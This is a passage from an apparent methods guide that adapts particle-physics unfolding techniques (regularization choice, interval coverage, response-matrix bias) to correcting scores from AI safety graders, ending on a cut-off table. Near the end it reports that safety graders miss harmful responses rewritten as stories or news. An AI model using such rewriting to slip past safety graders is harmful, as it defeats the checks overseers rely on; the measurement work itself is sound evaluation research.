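The penalty also helped on telescope samples with random class shares, so the smoothness of the true distribution can't fully explain the benefit. Bunse and colleagues attribute the improvement on these samples to neighbouring classes being easy to confuse. A method without a penalty tends to overestimate one class and underestimate the next, and the penalty limits how much the two estimates can differ.

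For a safety scale, the two explanations support opposite conclusions about using a penalty. Graders confuse neighbouring levels, often more than the review classifier did, which favours a penalty. But safety distributions are rough, which counts against one. On the same measure, the five-level example scores 0.039, about the same as the realistic reviews. A safer model with shares of 95%, 3%, 1%, 0.7% and 0.3% scores 0.135, rougher than the average random distribution in the review experiment, at 0.0995. The study's nearest match to a weak grader and a rough distribution is probably the telescope data with random shares, where the penalty reduced the error by about a tenth.

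## Choosing the regularization strength

The table below shows the trade-off between noise and bias as δ varies in the five-level example, with the ordinary slope penalty, 1,000 transcripts and a known response matrix. Typical errors are again root mean squared errors, and the last column gives the square root of the average squared error across all five levels. All figures except δ are percentages or percentage points.

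| δ | Average level 5 estimate (true 2) | Standard error, level 5 | Typical error, level 5 | Typical error, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inversion) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.0005 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The standard error falls steadily as δ rises, but the level 5 bias changes sign, from −0.6 points at δ = 0.005 to +0.7 at δ = 0.05. A weak penalty mostly removes the zigzag, which adds 1.7 points to the true level 5 share, so the estimate falls. A stronger penalty also removes a broader pattern that lowers the share, which raises the estimate again. Near δ = 0.02 the two effects cancel, and the typical error drops to 0.8 points. This cancellation is a coincidence of this distribution. For model B, whose true share is 4%, the same δ gives an average estimate of 2.3%.

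The best δ also depends on the sample size. With 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,000, the value that minimizes the error over all levels falls from about 0.004 to about 0.0005. An evaluator can't choose δ from a table like this one, because computing the bias requires the true shares. Physicists and statisticians have therefore proposed rules that use only the measured data.

### What each rule computes

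The simplest rule is to use the strongest regularization that still passes a goodness-of-fit test. For the test, the analyst applies the response matrix to the corrected distribution and compares the result with the measured counts. Zech (2016), in *Analysis of distorted measurements*, points out that the data can only set an upper limit on the strength. Using that limit is a pragmatic habit with no scientific justification, and it can erase real structure that a larger sample would reveal.

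The limit can be very loose. In the five-level example, δ = 0.05 gives a misfit of 7.9 on the average grades from 1,000 transcripts, and a chi-square test at the 5% level rejects only misfits above 9.5. The correction passes even though its estimates for levels 1 and 2 are off by 8 and 11 points.

The L-curve method is used to choose a strength that balances the fit against the penalty. The analyst repeats the correction at many strengths and plots the logarithm of the roughness against the logarithm of the misfit. The curve is often L-shaped. Starting from the corner, weakening the penalty makes the answer much rougher but hardly improves the fit, while strengthening it makes the fit much worse but hardly smooths the answer. Schmitt's program finds the corner by calculating where the curve bends most sharply.

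In cross-validation, the analyst instead leaves out one measured bin, computes the correction from the others, and predicts the missing count. After doing this for every bin at each strength, the analyst picks the strength with the smallest total prediction error. A five-level scale has only five bins to leave out, so an evaluator would do better to hold out a tenth of the transcripts at a time and predict their grades.

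Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, estimates the expected squared error without holding anything out. One version concerns the error in the predicted measurements. With the misfit in units of the measurement errors, it is

misfit + 2k − m

where m is the number of measured bins and k is the effective number of free parameters. A flexible fit follows the noise, which makes its misfit look too good, and the term 2k compensates. For a linear method like the slope penalty, k is the sum of the fractions that the filter keeps of each pattern. In the example it is 5 for inversion, 4.2 at δ = 0.005 and 3.4 at δ = 0.05.

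The Akaike information criterion is closely related. Volobouev (2014), in *On the Expectation-Maximization Unfolding with Smoothing*, minimizes

−2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1)

where L is the likelihood of the measured counts and N is the number of events. If the measurement errors are normal and their size is known, −2 ln L is the misfit plus a constant. The last term is tiny for 1,000 transcripts, so the two rules then choose almost the same strength.

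Marginal maximum likelihood, which *Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* proposes for particle physics, treats the penalty as a prior, so each value of δ makes some true distributions more plausible than others. For each δ, the method averages the probability of the observed counts over all possible true distributions, weighted by their plausibility, and then picks the δ with the highest average. Zech notes that fitting δ and the true distribution together, without averaging, would lead to no regularization.

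This rule likely has a weakness on safety scales, because a single δ describes how rough the whole distribution is. In the example, nearly all of the roughness comes from the step from level 1 to level 2. The rule would tend to set δ low enough to allow that step, which would leave too much noise in levels 2 to 5.

The last rule looks at the errors of the corrected bins. Inversion makes neighbouring errors strongly negatively correlated, while heavy smoothing makes them positively correlated. Schmitt's program can search for the strength in between. It computes a *global correlation coefficient* for each bin,

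ρᵢ = √(1 − 1/[(V⁻¹)ᵢᵢ Vᵢᵢ])

where V is the covariance matrix of the corrected counts. The coefficient is 0 if the errors in the other bins carry no information about the error in bin i, and 1 if they determine it completely. The program picks the strength with the lowest average (or lowest maximum) coefficient. An evaluator has to adapt this rule, because corrected shares always add up to 100%. Any four of the five errors then determine the fifth, V has no inverse, and every coefficient is 1 at every strength. Leaving one level out of V avoids this.

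### How the rules performed

Schmitt compared two of these rules on simulated momentum measurements of a heavy particle, with 17 true bins and about 4,600 events. The true distribution had a width of 1.80, while the simulation behind the response matrix assumed 2.00. With Tikhonov regularization, minimizing the average global correlation led to a stronger penalty than the L-curve did, which Schmitt reports is common. (Schmitt's parameter τ was 0.012 against 0.0068. The penalty is proportional to τ², so it was about three times as strong.)

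Both settings fitted the measured data well, with misfits of 15.0 and 13.4 where about 16 would be typical. The known truth separated them:

| Method and rule | Squared distance from the truth (about 16 if unbiased) | Fitted width (true 1.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 12.6 | 1.80 ± 0.06 |
| Tikhonov, L-curve | 28.0 | 1.86 ± 0.06 |
| Tikhonov, minimum global correlation | 100.8 | 1.97 ± 0.05 |
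| D'Agostini, minimum global correlation (20 iterations) | 17.9 | 1.91 ± 0.07 |
| IDS, minimum global correlation (3 iterations) | 158.0 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |

IDS, short for iterative dynamically stabilized unfolding, mixes D'Agostini's updates with bin-by-bin factors. Its poor result shows a flaw in the correlation rule, which gives the best possible score to pure bin-by-bin factors even though they are badly biased. These factors correct each bin separately, so their global correlation is zero. With 30 iterations, IDS had a distance of only 13.4.

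Schmitt judges the L-curve result acceptable, though a distance of 28.0 or more would occur only 3% of the time if the result were unbiased. The comparison used a single simulated data set. The distances are measured in units of the estimated errors. Regularization shrinks these estimates, so a large distance partly reflects errors that are too small.

In tests, Volobouev's criterion chose nearly the best amount of smoothing for a distribution with two peaks. It smoothed a steeply falling distribution far too much, because 57.8% of the measured bins were empty and the method overestimated k. Multiplying k by the fraction of filled bins largely fixed this. A five-level scale has few bins that could be empty, but a finer scale with rare severe grades could have the same problem.

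*Risk Estimators for Choosing Regularization Parameters in Ill-Posed Problems* (Burger, Dette and Wübbeling, 2017) studies SURE in theory and in simulations. It concludes that choosing the strength by unbiased risk estimation is unreliable when inversion strongly amplifies noise. The version that estimates error in the unknowns did worst, and the version that estimates error in the predicted measurements had similar but milder problems.

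*Comparison of unfolding methods using RooFitUnfold* (Brenner, Verschuuren et al., 2019) tested choosing the regularization strength that minimizes the mean squared error averaged over all bins, which requires simulations with a known truth. The team used a falling spectrum with 20 bins and 10,000 events, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Four adjustable methods, including Tikhonov regularization and D'Agostini iteration, reproduced the spectrum with no detectable average bias. When the team unfolded a steeper spectrum with the original response matrix, the bias grew noticeably in a few bins. In both cases the rule chose too much regularization for the usual error bars to contain the true values as often as they should, so the team also tried requiring correct average coverage.

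Their last experiment suggests that the kind of assumption can matter as much as its strength. The team unfolded increasingly distorted versions of a two-peaked distribution, using a response matrix from the undistorted one. The bias grew with the distortion for three methods that rely on the simulated distribution, but hardly changed for Schmitt's program, which here penalized only roughness. The other three did better when the distortion was small, so starting from a previous model's results helps most when little has changed.

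Many analysts choose the regularization strength without a rule. In *Unfolding* (2024), Kuusela warns against software defaults such as RooUnfold's four D'Agostini iterations. Schmitt expects the number of iterations needed for convergence to grow with the square of the number of bins, so the degree of smoothing after four iterations depends on the binning. A default that is reasonable for five levels would therefore stop much too early on 40 bins. Kuusela prefers an objective rule based on the data, but reports limited experience of how the rules compare in typical problems. *Unfolding of differential energy spectra in the MAGIC experiment* (2007), from a gamma-ray telescope, similarly concludes that no published criterion is best in all cases, because the best strength depends on the unknown distribution.

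### The rare severe category

Most of these rules use a criterion computed over the whole histogram, and a rare category contributes little to the total. In the five-level example at δ = 0.005, level 5 accounts for less than 2% of the total squared error. A rule that perfectly minimized the error in the predicted grades would give a δ of about 0.003, and one that minimized the error over all five true shares would give about 0.004. At either value, the typical error at level 5 is 1.1 to 1.2 points, which is worse than the 0.9 points for the uncorrected share.

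Physicists see the same conflict within a single spectrum. In *A practical way to regularize unfolding of sharply varying spectra* (2019), the regularization strength chosen with the L-curve method was a reasonable compromise. Weaker settings gave results further from the true spectrum at high momentum, and a stronger one gave a result further from it around the peak.

One response is to change what the rule minimizes, for example by dividing each squared error by the true count to give sparse bins more weight, though Zech finds that this usually leads to similar conclusions. An evaluator whose decision depends on level 5 can also minimize the error at that level alone and use the resulting δ only there.

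Changing the penalty can help more than tuning δ. With the ordinary slope penalty, the typical error over all levels is at least about 3.9 points for every δ. The restricted penalty from the previous section reduces it to 2.1 points at δ = 0.05 without tuning, though the example favours that penalty.

### Choosing after seeing the result

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model if more than 1.5% of its responses are at level 5. On the average grades, δ = 0.005 gives 1.4%, so the model passes. Inversion gives 2.0% and δ = 0.05 gives 2.7%, so the model fails under either. All three corrections pass the goodness-of-fit test. Someone who tries several strengths before picking one can therefore get either answer, and may sincerely believe that the curve they prefer looks the most natural.

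Physicists often allow some judgement in choosing the strength. The MAGIC analysis has a standard criterion but lets the analyst choose another strength by hand based on the diagnostics. Zech thinks inspecting the results by eye is probably as good as the formal rules in most cases, provided nobody uses the unfolded histogram to estimate parameters. *Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* is more critical of strengths fixed "by hand". Judgement by eye is harder to defend in a safety evaluation, where the person choosing may have a stake in the result.

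The remedy is to fix the rule for choosing the strength before seeing any corrected scores. The rule may still use the data, for example through an L-curve computed by a program that nobody adjusts afterwards. However, Volobouev found that choosing the strength from the data adds uncertainty that the usual error formula omits.

### A procedure for evaluators

The first step is to check whether the correction needs regularization. The response matrix and a rough guess at the shares are enough to predict the standard error of inversion before grading begins. Inversion is often precise enough for a yes-or-no score or a mean level. It is not precise enough for level 5 in the example, but 200 random hand labels do as well there as the penalty at δ = 0.05. Regularization is therefore worth considering mainly when hand labels for the model under test are unavailable.

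Before grading the model under test, evaluators who need regularization should write down the penalty or starting guess, the quantity the decision depends on, the error measure, and the rule for choosing the strength.

The analyst can then tune the strength on simulated scores. In Zech's version, the analyst unfolds the real data at a provisional strength and treats the result as the true distribution. The analyst then simulates about 100 data sets from it, finds the best strength for each, and averages these strengths. This can work well. In one example from *Data Unfolding with Mean Integrated Square Error Optimization* (2024), tuning on resampled data gave a strength of 6.95, compared with 6.52 when the true distribution was known.

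Zech argues that the best strength depends mainly on the detector and less on the shape of the true distribution, but this is doubtful for a rare category. A provisional result is also already smoothed, so tuning on it alone can favour too much smoothing. Evaluators should therefore choose several plausible true distributions in advance, including a rough one like model B. They should also draw a new calibration set in each simulation to account for errors in the response matrix.

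The next table shows a simplified version of this, with a known matrix and 1,000 transcripts. It includes the safer model from the previous section, whose true level 5 share is 0.3%. Each cell gives the average level 5 estimate in per cent, with the typical error in brackets.

| δ | Model A (true 2) | Model B (true 4) | Safer model (true 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 (2.0) | 4.0 (2.0) | 0.3 (1.3) |
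| 0.0005 | 1.8 (1.7) | 3.5 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.1) |
| 0.005 | 1.4 (1.1) | 2.1 (2.1) | −1.0 (1.4) |
| 0.05 | 2.7 (1.0) | 2.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.8) |

The strongest penalty gives the smallest typical error for all three models. But it nearly erases the difference between models A and B, and more than triples the safer model's share. An evaluator who wants to compare models should tune the penalty on the error in the difference between them, not on the error in each score.

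Finally, the evaluator should report the result at the chosen strength, at a tenth of it, at ten times it, and with no regularization (inversion), alongside the raw shares. If the decision changes within that range of strengths, the evaluator should state that the decision depends on the smoothness assumption and collect more labels before relying on that decision.

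## Intervals that contain the true value as often as they claim

The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below an estimate to 1.96 above it. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true share. The percentage that do is the interval's *coverage*. Inversion has coverage close to 95% because its estimate is unbiased. Regularization adds a bias that the standard error leaves out, so the interval is centred in the wrong place and too short.

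### How bias reduces coverage

The interval contains the true value when the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of it. Bias moves the centre of the estimates away from the true value, so fewer of them land that close. Kuusela (2016), in *Uncertainty quantification in unfolding elementary particle spectra at the Large Hadron Collider*, derived the resulting coverage for methods such as Tikhonov regularization with normally distributed noise:

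coverage = Φ(b + 1.96) − Φ(b − 1.96)

Here b is the bias divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With no bias, the coverage is 95%. A bias of half a standard error in either direction reduces it to 92%, one standard error to 83%, two to 48% and three to 15%.

The next table applies the formula to level 5 of the five-level example, with the ordinary slope penalty, 1,000 transcripts and a known response matrix. The true level 5 share is 2% for model A and 4% for model B. Errors and lengths are in percentage points.

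| Method | Typical error, model A | Interval length, model A | Coverage, model A | Coverage, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 2.0 | 7.8 | 95% | 95% |
| δ = 0.0005 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 95% | 94% |
| δ = 0.005 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 90% | 48% |
| δ = 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79% | 62% |
| Raw score | 0.9 | 2.0 | 69% | 54% |

For model A, the methods with the smallest typical error have the worst coverage, because they have more bias and less variance, and both increase b. The formula treats the standard error as known, but in practice the evaluator estimates it from the same grades, which can shift the figures for the biased methods by a few points.

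If the evaluator keeps δ fixed, collecting more data makes coverage worse, because the standard error shrinks but the bias does not. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 transcripts lowers coverage for model A at δ = 0.05 from 79% to 5%.

### Undercoverage in physics simulations

Physicists can measure coverage by simulating many data sets from a spectrum they have chosen. In one study, Kuusela compared several 95% intervals at a single point of a spectrum. When the regularization strength was chosen to minimize the average squared error, the interval contained the true value 36% of the time. When it was chosen by marginal maximum likelihood, coverage was 48%. Inversion reached 95%, but its intervals were more than a million times as long as the regularized ones. Kuusela reports similar undercoverage when the strength is chosen by cross-validation or the L-curve.

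Better-known statistical intervals don't solve the problem. *Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* tested several of them on a spectrum with two peaks above a flat background, blurred by detector noise as wide as the peaks. The study used 40 measured bins and about 10,000 events per data set, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

The first candidate was the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by generating new data sets that resemble the observed one and repeating the analysis on each. In the percentile version, the interval spans the middle 95% of the repeated estimates. These intervals contained the true value 82% of the time on average across the spectrum, but only 33% of the time near the higher peak. Every repetition smooths the peak in the same way, so the repeated estimates scatter around the biased value rather than the true one.

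The "basic" bootstrap adjusts for bias by simulating new data from the regularized estimate, measuring how far the repeated estimates shift, and moving the interval the other way. Its coverage averaged only 79%. Regularization has already partly flattened the peaks in the estimate, so smoothing it again shows only part of the original bias.

The other candidate was the Bayesian credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. It would contain the true value 95% of the time if each experiment had a new true spectrum drawn from the prior. But the true spectrum is fixed, and parts of it may be much less smooth than the prior implies. In the simulations, credible intervals had coverage above 95% over most of the spectrum but 74.5% near the higher peak. Averaging coverage over the spectrum would have hidden this failure. On a safety scale, average coverage over all five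 levels could likewise look fine while the interval for the severe level contains the true value too rarely.

### Undersmoothing

The simplest remedy is to regularize less than the best point estimate requires. The analyst starts with a regularization strength chosen by a method such as the L-curve, then reduces it until the estimated coverage is close to the target. This *undersmoothing* reduces bias but increases variance, which, unlike bias, is included in the standard error.

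UndersmoothedUnfolding, an extension to Schmitt's program, automates the search. Its documentation describes a test on a distribution with two peaks, using 68% intervals, the usual level for error bars in physics. When the L-curve chose the regularization strength, the interval at the highest bin contained the true value in about 20% of 10,000 simulated data sets. With undersmoothing, this coverage was close to 68%. The user sets a tolerance for how far coverage may fall below the intended level, so a tolerance of 0.01 means aiming for 67% here.

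Undersmoothing makes the intervals longer. In a comparison that Kuusela presents, the average length rose from 66 to 238 events, and from 29 to 308 when the penalty pulled the answer towards a simulated spectrum. In the five-level example, δ = 0.0005 restores the coverage for models A and B almost completely, but the resulting interval is only 17% shorter than the one from inversion.

An evaluator can use different regularization strengths for the estimate and the interval. A strongly regularized estimate may still be the best single number, and the evaluator can report it with an interval from a weaker penalty or from inversion. The estimate will then be off-centre in the interval, and the evaluator should explain why.

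### Iterative bias correction

*Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* proposes estimating the bias by simulation and subtracting it, several times over:

1. Treat the current estimate as the true spectrum, and simulate new measurements from it.
2. Apply the regularized correction to each simulated data set, and average the results.
3. Subtract the current estimate from this average. The difference is the estimated bias.
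4. Subtract the estimated bias from the original estimate, and set any negative values to zero.
5. Return to the first step with the new estimate.

To form an interval, the analyst generates many data sets from the observed counts, runs the whole procedure on each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the two-peak simulation, five rounds raised the average coverage to 94.6% and the lowest coverage to 91.7%. With only 1,000 events per data set, the lowest coverage was 85%, even after 15 rounds. More rounds improved coverage but made the intervals more jagged.

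In Kuusela's study of a single point, intervals from bias correction and undersmoothing both contained the true value about 93% of the time when the data determined the amount of correction. The marginal-likelihood interval contained it only 48% of the time. The better coverage required intervals roughly three times as long, averaging 0.079 for bias correction and 0.091 for undersmoothing, compared with 0.030 for marginal likelihood.

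The method can fail on a safety scale. If a penalty keeps a fraction f of a pattern in the data, N rounds of correction raise that fraction to 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ⁺¹. At δ = 0.05, the slope penalty keeps 5% of the zigzag across the five levels, and five rounds raise that to only 26%. The same five rounds restore the broader patterns almost completely. The errors in these patterns partly cancelled at level 5 before the correction, but they no longer do afterwards.

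For model A, the level 5 bias changes from +0.7 points to −1.1, and coverage stays at about 78%. For model B, it grows from −1.1 points to −2.6, and coverage falls from 62% to 25%. The first round already goes the wrong way, because simulating from model B's smoothed estimate suggests a bias of +0.5 points. (These figures leave out the step that sets negative values to zero.)

A weaker starting penalty, δ = 0.005, avoids this. Five rounds then give 95% coverage for both models, and the intervals for model A average 7.1 points in length, compared with 7.8 for inversion. According to the paper, bias correction may not be enough when the spectrum has sharp peaks or falls steeply, and the shares here fall steeply after level 1.

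### Strict bounds

The methods so far start with an estimate and add a margin. Stanley, Patil and Kuusela (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification for wide-bin unfolding*, instead calculate the ends of the interval directly and use no smoothness penalty. Their first method, *one-at-a-time strict bounds*, works like this for the level 5 share:

1. Find the shares that fit the grades best, allowing no negative values, and note the misfit.
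2. Keep every set of non-negative shares whose misfit exceeds that minimum by at most 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.
3. Take the smallest and largest level 5 shares among the sets that remain.

If negative shares are allowed and the matrix is invertible, the result is the ordinary interval from inversion. For model A's average grades, that interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, while the strict bounds run from 0% to 4.9%. Banning negative shares raises the lower end to 0%, and it also lowers the upper end because a level 5 share near 5.9% would fit the grades only if the level 4 share were negative.

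An analyst can add other known constraints. Physicists know that a jet spectrum falls with momentum and flattens as it falls, and in the team's simulations these two constraints shortened the intervals considerably without reducing coverage below 95%. If an evaluator assumed that shares never rise from one harm level to the next, model A's interval would shrink to between 0% and 3.8%. But the assumption is false for model B, which has nothing at level 4 and 4% at level 5, so an interval that relied on it could easily miss the true value.

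Each interval is meant to cover one quantity 95% of the time. An evaluator who wants the intervals for all five levels to contain the true values at once would need to raise the limit on the misfit from 3.84 to 9.49, which would make the intervals from inversion 57% longer.

### Prior-optimized intervals

In 2021 the team had no general proof that strict bounds reach their stated coverage, so they also developed *prior-optimized* intervals, for which there is a proof. Each end of the interval is a weighted sum of the measured counts plus or minus a margin, and the analyst fixes the weights before seeing the data. For the upper end, the weighted sum must on average be at least the true value, whatever the true distribution is. Adding 1.96 standard errors then gives an upper limit that holds at least 97.5% of the time. For the lower end, the sum must on average be at most the true value, and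 the margin is subtracted.

Many sets of weights meet this condition. The analyst picks the set that gives the shortest interval on average under a prior guess at the true distribution. A poor guess makes the interval longer but leaves its coverage intact, whereas a poor prior can make a Bayesian interval contain the true value less often than it claims.

The five-level grader allows a simple version of the upper limit. It gives a 5 to three-quarters of true level 5 responses, so dividing the share graded 5 by 0.75 can't, on average, understate the true share. For model A this gives 2.75%/0.75, or 3.7%, and adding the margin raises the upper limit to 5.0%. That is almost as low as the strict bound, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. But more transcripts could never bring this limit below 3.7%, because the calculation counts every response graded 5 as truly severe.

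Stanley, Patil and Kuusela compared the methods on simulated data with about 10,000 events, 40 measured bins and 10 reported bins. Strict bounds were the shortest for most bins, followed closely by prior-optimized intervals. Both were shorter than intervals from inversion, which did not require values to be non-negative. An analyst can calculate the prior-optimized weights once and reuse them, which would suit an evaluator who applies one grader to many models.

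The missing proof for strict bounds turned out to be impossible. Stanley, Batlle and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems via data-adaptive sampling-based calibration*, explain that earlier work had refuted the general claim: when constraints apply, 3.84 can be too small a limit. Their replacement finds the limit by simulation:

1. Use the data to rule out distributions that fit very badly, leaving a set that contains the true one with, say, 99% probability.
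2. Sample many distributions from this set, and simulate data from each.
3. For each sampled distribution, find how large the extra misfit of the true value can be by chance, for example the level that it exceeds 4% of the time.
4. Use the largest of these limits in place of 3.84.

The two allowances for error, 1% and 4%, add up to the 5% that a 95% interval permits. The team fits a curve to the simulated limits because they can't simulate every distribution in the set. In the team's experiments, the new intervals reached the stated coverage, including in cases where strict bounds did not. They were also shorter on average in a large test modelled on particle physics. The main drawback is the computation required, which would be modest for a five-level scale.

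### Including errors in the response matrix

All the intervals above treat the response matrix as known. When it is estimated from 40 labels per level, the standard error of the level 5 share obtained by inverting the matrix rises from 2.0 points to about 4.9. 95% intervals that still used 2.0 points would contain the true share only about 57% of the time.

*Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* suggests, without testing it, that the bootstrap can include this uncertainty. In each repetition, the evaluator would resample the labelled responses with replacement to form a new calibration set, keeping the number at each level fixed if the original set had quotas. The evaluator would then estimate a new matrix from that set, draw a new sample of graded transcripts, and repeat the whole correction. The spread of the results reflects noise from both the calibration set and the graded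 transcripts. It still leaves out the regularization bias, so the evaluator would need to combine this bootstrap with inversion or one of the remedies above.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the smallest singular value is close to its own standard error, because some of the resampled matrices will be nearly impossible to invert. The simple upper limit avoids this problem because it uses only one entry of the matrix. If the evaluator estimates the 0.75 from 40 truly severe responses, the limit for model A rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%, while the upper end of the interval from inversion rises from 5.9% to 11.6%.

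### Checking coverage by simulation

An evaluator can test any of these intervals before using it, with the same kind of simulation used to tune the regularization strength. Each simulation should run the complete procedure, including the choice of strength, and record whether the interval contains the true share. After 1,000 simulations from each plausible true distribution, the evaluator can report coverage separately for each level.

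With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 90%. The evaluator should judge the procedure by its worst coverage among the plausible distributions, not by the average. In the example, δ = 0.005 gives coverage of 90% for model A, which looks tolerable, but only 48% for model B.

Simulating only from the regularized estimate would repeat the mistake of the basic bootstrap. For model B at δ = 0.05, the estimated bias would even have the wrong sign.

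Simulation also shows problems that the coverage formula does not capture when severe grades are rare. For the safer model, whose true level 5 share is 0.3%, the grader gives a 5 to an average of 4 responses in 1,000. In about 2% of runs it gives none, and the usual interval around the raw share then has zero length.

An evaluator comparing two models should also check the interval for the difference between them. At δ = 0.05, a 95% interval for the difference between models A and B contains the true difference only 49% of the time, which is lower than the coverage for either model alone.

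## Corrections that mislead because the response matrix is wrong

An interval can account for noise in the grades and calibration labels, but not for a response matrix that describes different conditions from those under test. In the earlier example, where the true rate is 10%, a drop in the yes-or-no grader's specificity from 80% to 70% raises the flagged share from 27% to 36%. A correction that still uses 80% then gives an estimate of 23%, and grading more transcripts only narrows the interval around that wrong value.

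The size of this error follows from the correction formula. If the sensitivity differs from its calibrated value by ΔSe and the false-alarm rate by ΔFa, the average corrected rate is wrong by

[θ ΔSe + (1 − θ) ΔFa] / J

The numerator is the shift in the raw score, which the correction divides by Youden's index J, so a raw shift of 9 points becomes 13 here. An outdated matrix therefore distorts the corrected score more when the grader is weak, which is also when a correction seems most necessary.

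### Merged categories

Suppose an evaluator in the five-level example needs only the total share at levels 4 and 5, which is 7% for model A. One shortcut is to merge levels 4 and 5 into "severe" and levels 1 to 3 into "not severe", then apply the yes-or-no correction. Two categories leave much less noise to amplify.

However, the error rates of a merged category are averages over the levels inside it, weighted by how common each level is in the calibration set. The grader never gives a 4 or 5 to a response from level 1 or 2, but it gives a 4 to a quarter of those from level 3. Only 8 in 93 of model A's non-severe responses are at level 3, so the grader's false-alarm rate on model A is 2.2%. In a calibration set with equal numbers at all five levels, a third of the non-severe responses are at level 3, which gives a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The grader puts only 7.75% of model A's responses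 at level 4 or 5, so a correction that uses the 8.3% rate produces a negative estimate of model A's share of severe responses.

The table shows the results for 1,000 transcripts. The standard errors treat the measured error rates as exact.

| Correction | Calibration set | Severe share (true 7%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | Same mix as model A | 7.0% | 1.1 |
| Two categories | Equal numbers at each level | −0.7% | 1.1 |
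| Levels 1, 2 and 3 separate, 4 and 5 merged | Equal numbers at each level | 6.2% | 1.7 |
| All five levels, then add 4 and 5 | Any mix | 7.0% | 3.5 |

The error in the second row is *wide-bin bias*. It is about seven times the standard error, and the interval does not reveal it. An evaluator could easily run into this bias, because they almost have to use quotas when some levels are rare.

Inverting all five levels first avoids the bias, since each column of the full matrix describes a single level, but it triples the standard error. Merging levels 1 to 3 causes nearly all of the bias, so the compromise in the third row keeps them separate and merges only 4 and 5. Its typical error is 1.9 points, even with the wrong mix.

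Weighting the calibration responses to match the model's mix would also remove the bias, but the evaluator has to know that mix. Estimating it from the full inversion doesn't help, because the two-category correction then gives the same answer as the full inversion, with the same noise.

Reusing a calibration set on another model causes the same problem. Correcting model B's scores with the merged error rates from model A gives a severe share of 6.7% when the true share is 4%, because B has more responses at level 3. The same rates give −1.3% for the safer model from earlier sections, whose true share is 1%. A yes-or-no grader can have this problem too, because "harmful" covers everything from mild to catastrophic. Medical researchers call this effect spectrum bias. For example, a test often looks more sensitive in patients with advanced disease.

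In physics, the levels inside a merged category become a continuous range of values inside a bin. Stanley and colleagues write the response matrix as

Kᵢⱼ = ∫ P(measured in bin i | true value t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where both integrals run over true bin j and f is the true spectrum. The matrix therefore depends on the shape of the spectrum that the physicists are trying to measure. They substitute a simulated spectrum, and the wider the bin, the more its shape matters.

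The team tested this on a spectrum with two peaks, at −2 and 2, using a simulation that was only slightly wrong: it put the peaks at −1.8 and 1.8 and got their widths slightly off. With 10 wide bins, seven of the ten 95% intervals contained the true count far too rarely. When the team inverted 40 narrow bins and then combined them into the same 10, coverage returned to the intended level and the intervals became much longer. The team calls the complete recovery "perhaps fortuitous", because 40 bins did not entirely remove the dependence on the simulation. The strict bounds described earlier allow still narrower bins.

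In *Analysis of distorted measurements*, Zech found a similar bias after building the response matrix from a flat simulated spectrum. With about 10 bins, the fitted width of a narrow peak was off by about 15%, and the average bias did not depend on the number of events. Zech knew of no simple fix and recommended adjusting the simulated spectrum until it agrees with the data.

### Bin-by-bin factors

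The bin-by-bin factors mentioned earlier are ratios of true to measured counts and don't use the response matrix. If an evaluator takes them from an earlier model, the whole corrected distribution looks very much like that model's. The next table shows model A's factors applied to model B's average grades. All figures except the factors are percentages.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
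|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, graded | 56.5 | 26.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Factor from model A | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Model B, corrected | 70.3 | 14.7 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Model A, true | 70 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B, true | 72 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 |

*Handbook of LHC Higgs Cross Sections* (2016) gives the bias in each bin:

bias = (factor from the simulation − correct factor) × measured count

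At level 5, the correct factor for model B is 4/3, or 1.33, so the bias is (0.73 − 1.33) × 3, or −1.8 points. With 1,000 transcripts, the standard error is only 0.4 points. The bias is zero if the simulation is right, but nobody can know whether it is before the measurement.

The method is appealing because its variance is low. *Unfolding of differential energy spectra in the MAGIC experiment* calls it simple and stable. However, when Schmitt passed the corrected spectrum back through the response matrix, it predicted 4,521 events, while the detector had recorded 4,584. The misfit was 34.7, compared with a misfit of zero for exact inversion.

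Physicists who use the factors try to estimate the bias. The Higgs handbook describes comparing a baseline simulation with the largest departure from it that analysts expect, and adding the difference to the uncertainty. *Measurement of multi-jet cross sections at ATLAS* (2011) includes the spread between the factors from two simulation programs in its uncertainty.

That spread is informative only if the truth lies between the simulations. An evaluator with labels from model A and from the safer model would get level 5 factors of 0.73 and 0.75. Their close agreement would be falsely reassuring, because model B needs a factor of 1.33.

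### Hidden variables

Separating the levels does not help when the grader's errors depend on something other than the level. *A response-matrix-centred approach to presenting cross-section measurements* (2019) describes this problem for neutrino experiments. A detector may record particles less efficiently at some angles. If two theories predict different angles, the average efficiency at a given momentum differs between them, and a matrix binned only in momentum is wrong for at least one. A fully general matrix would need bins in every true variable that affects the detector. The paper adds that physicists don't need to include them all when chance fluctuations are already the main source of error.

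For a grader, an obvious candidate is writing style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human labels for the rewritten responses agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. Four open safety graders then scored every version:

| Grader | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
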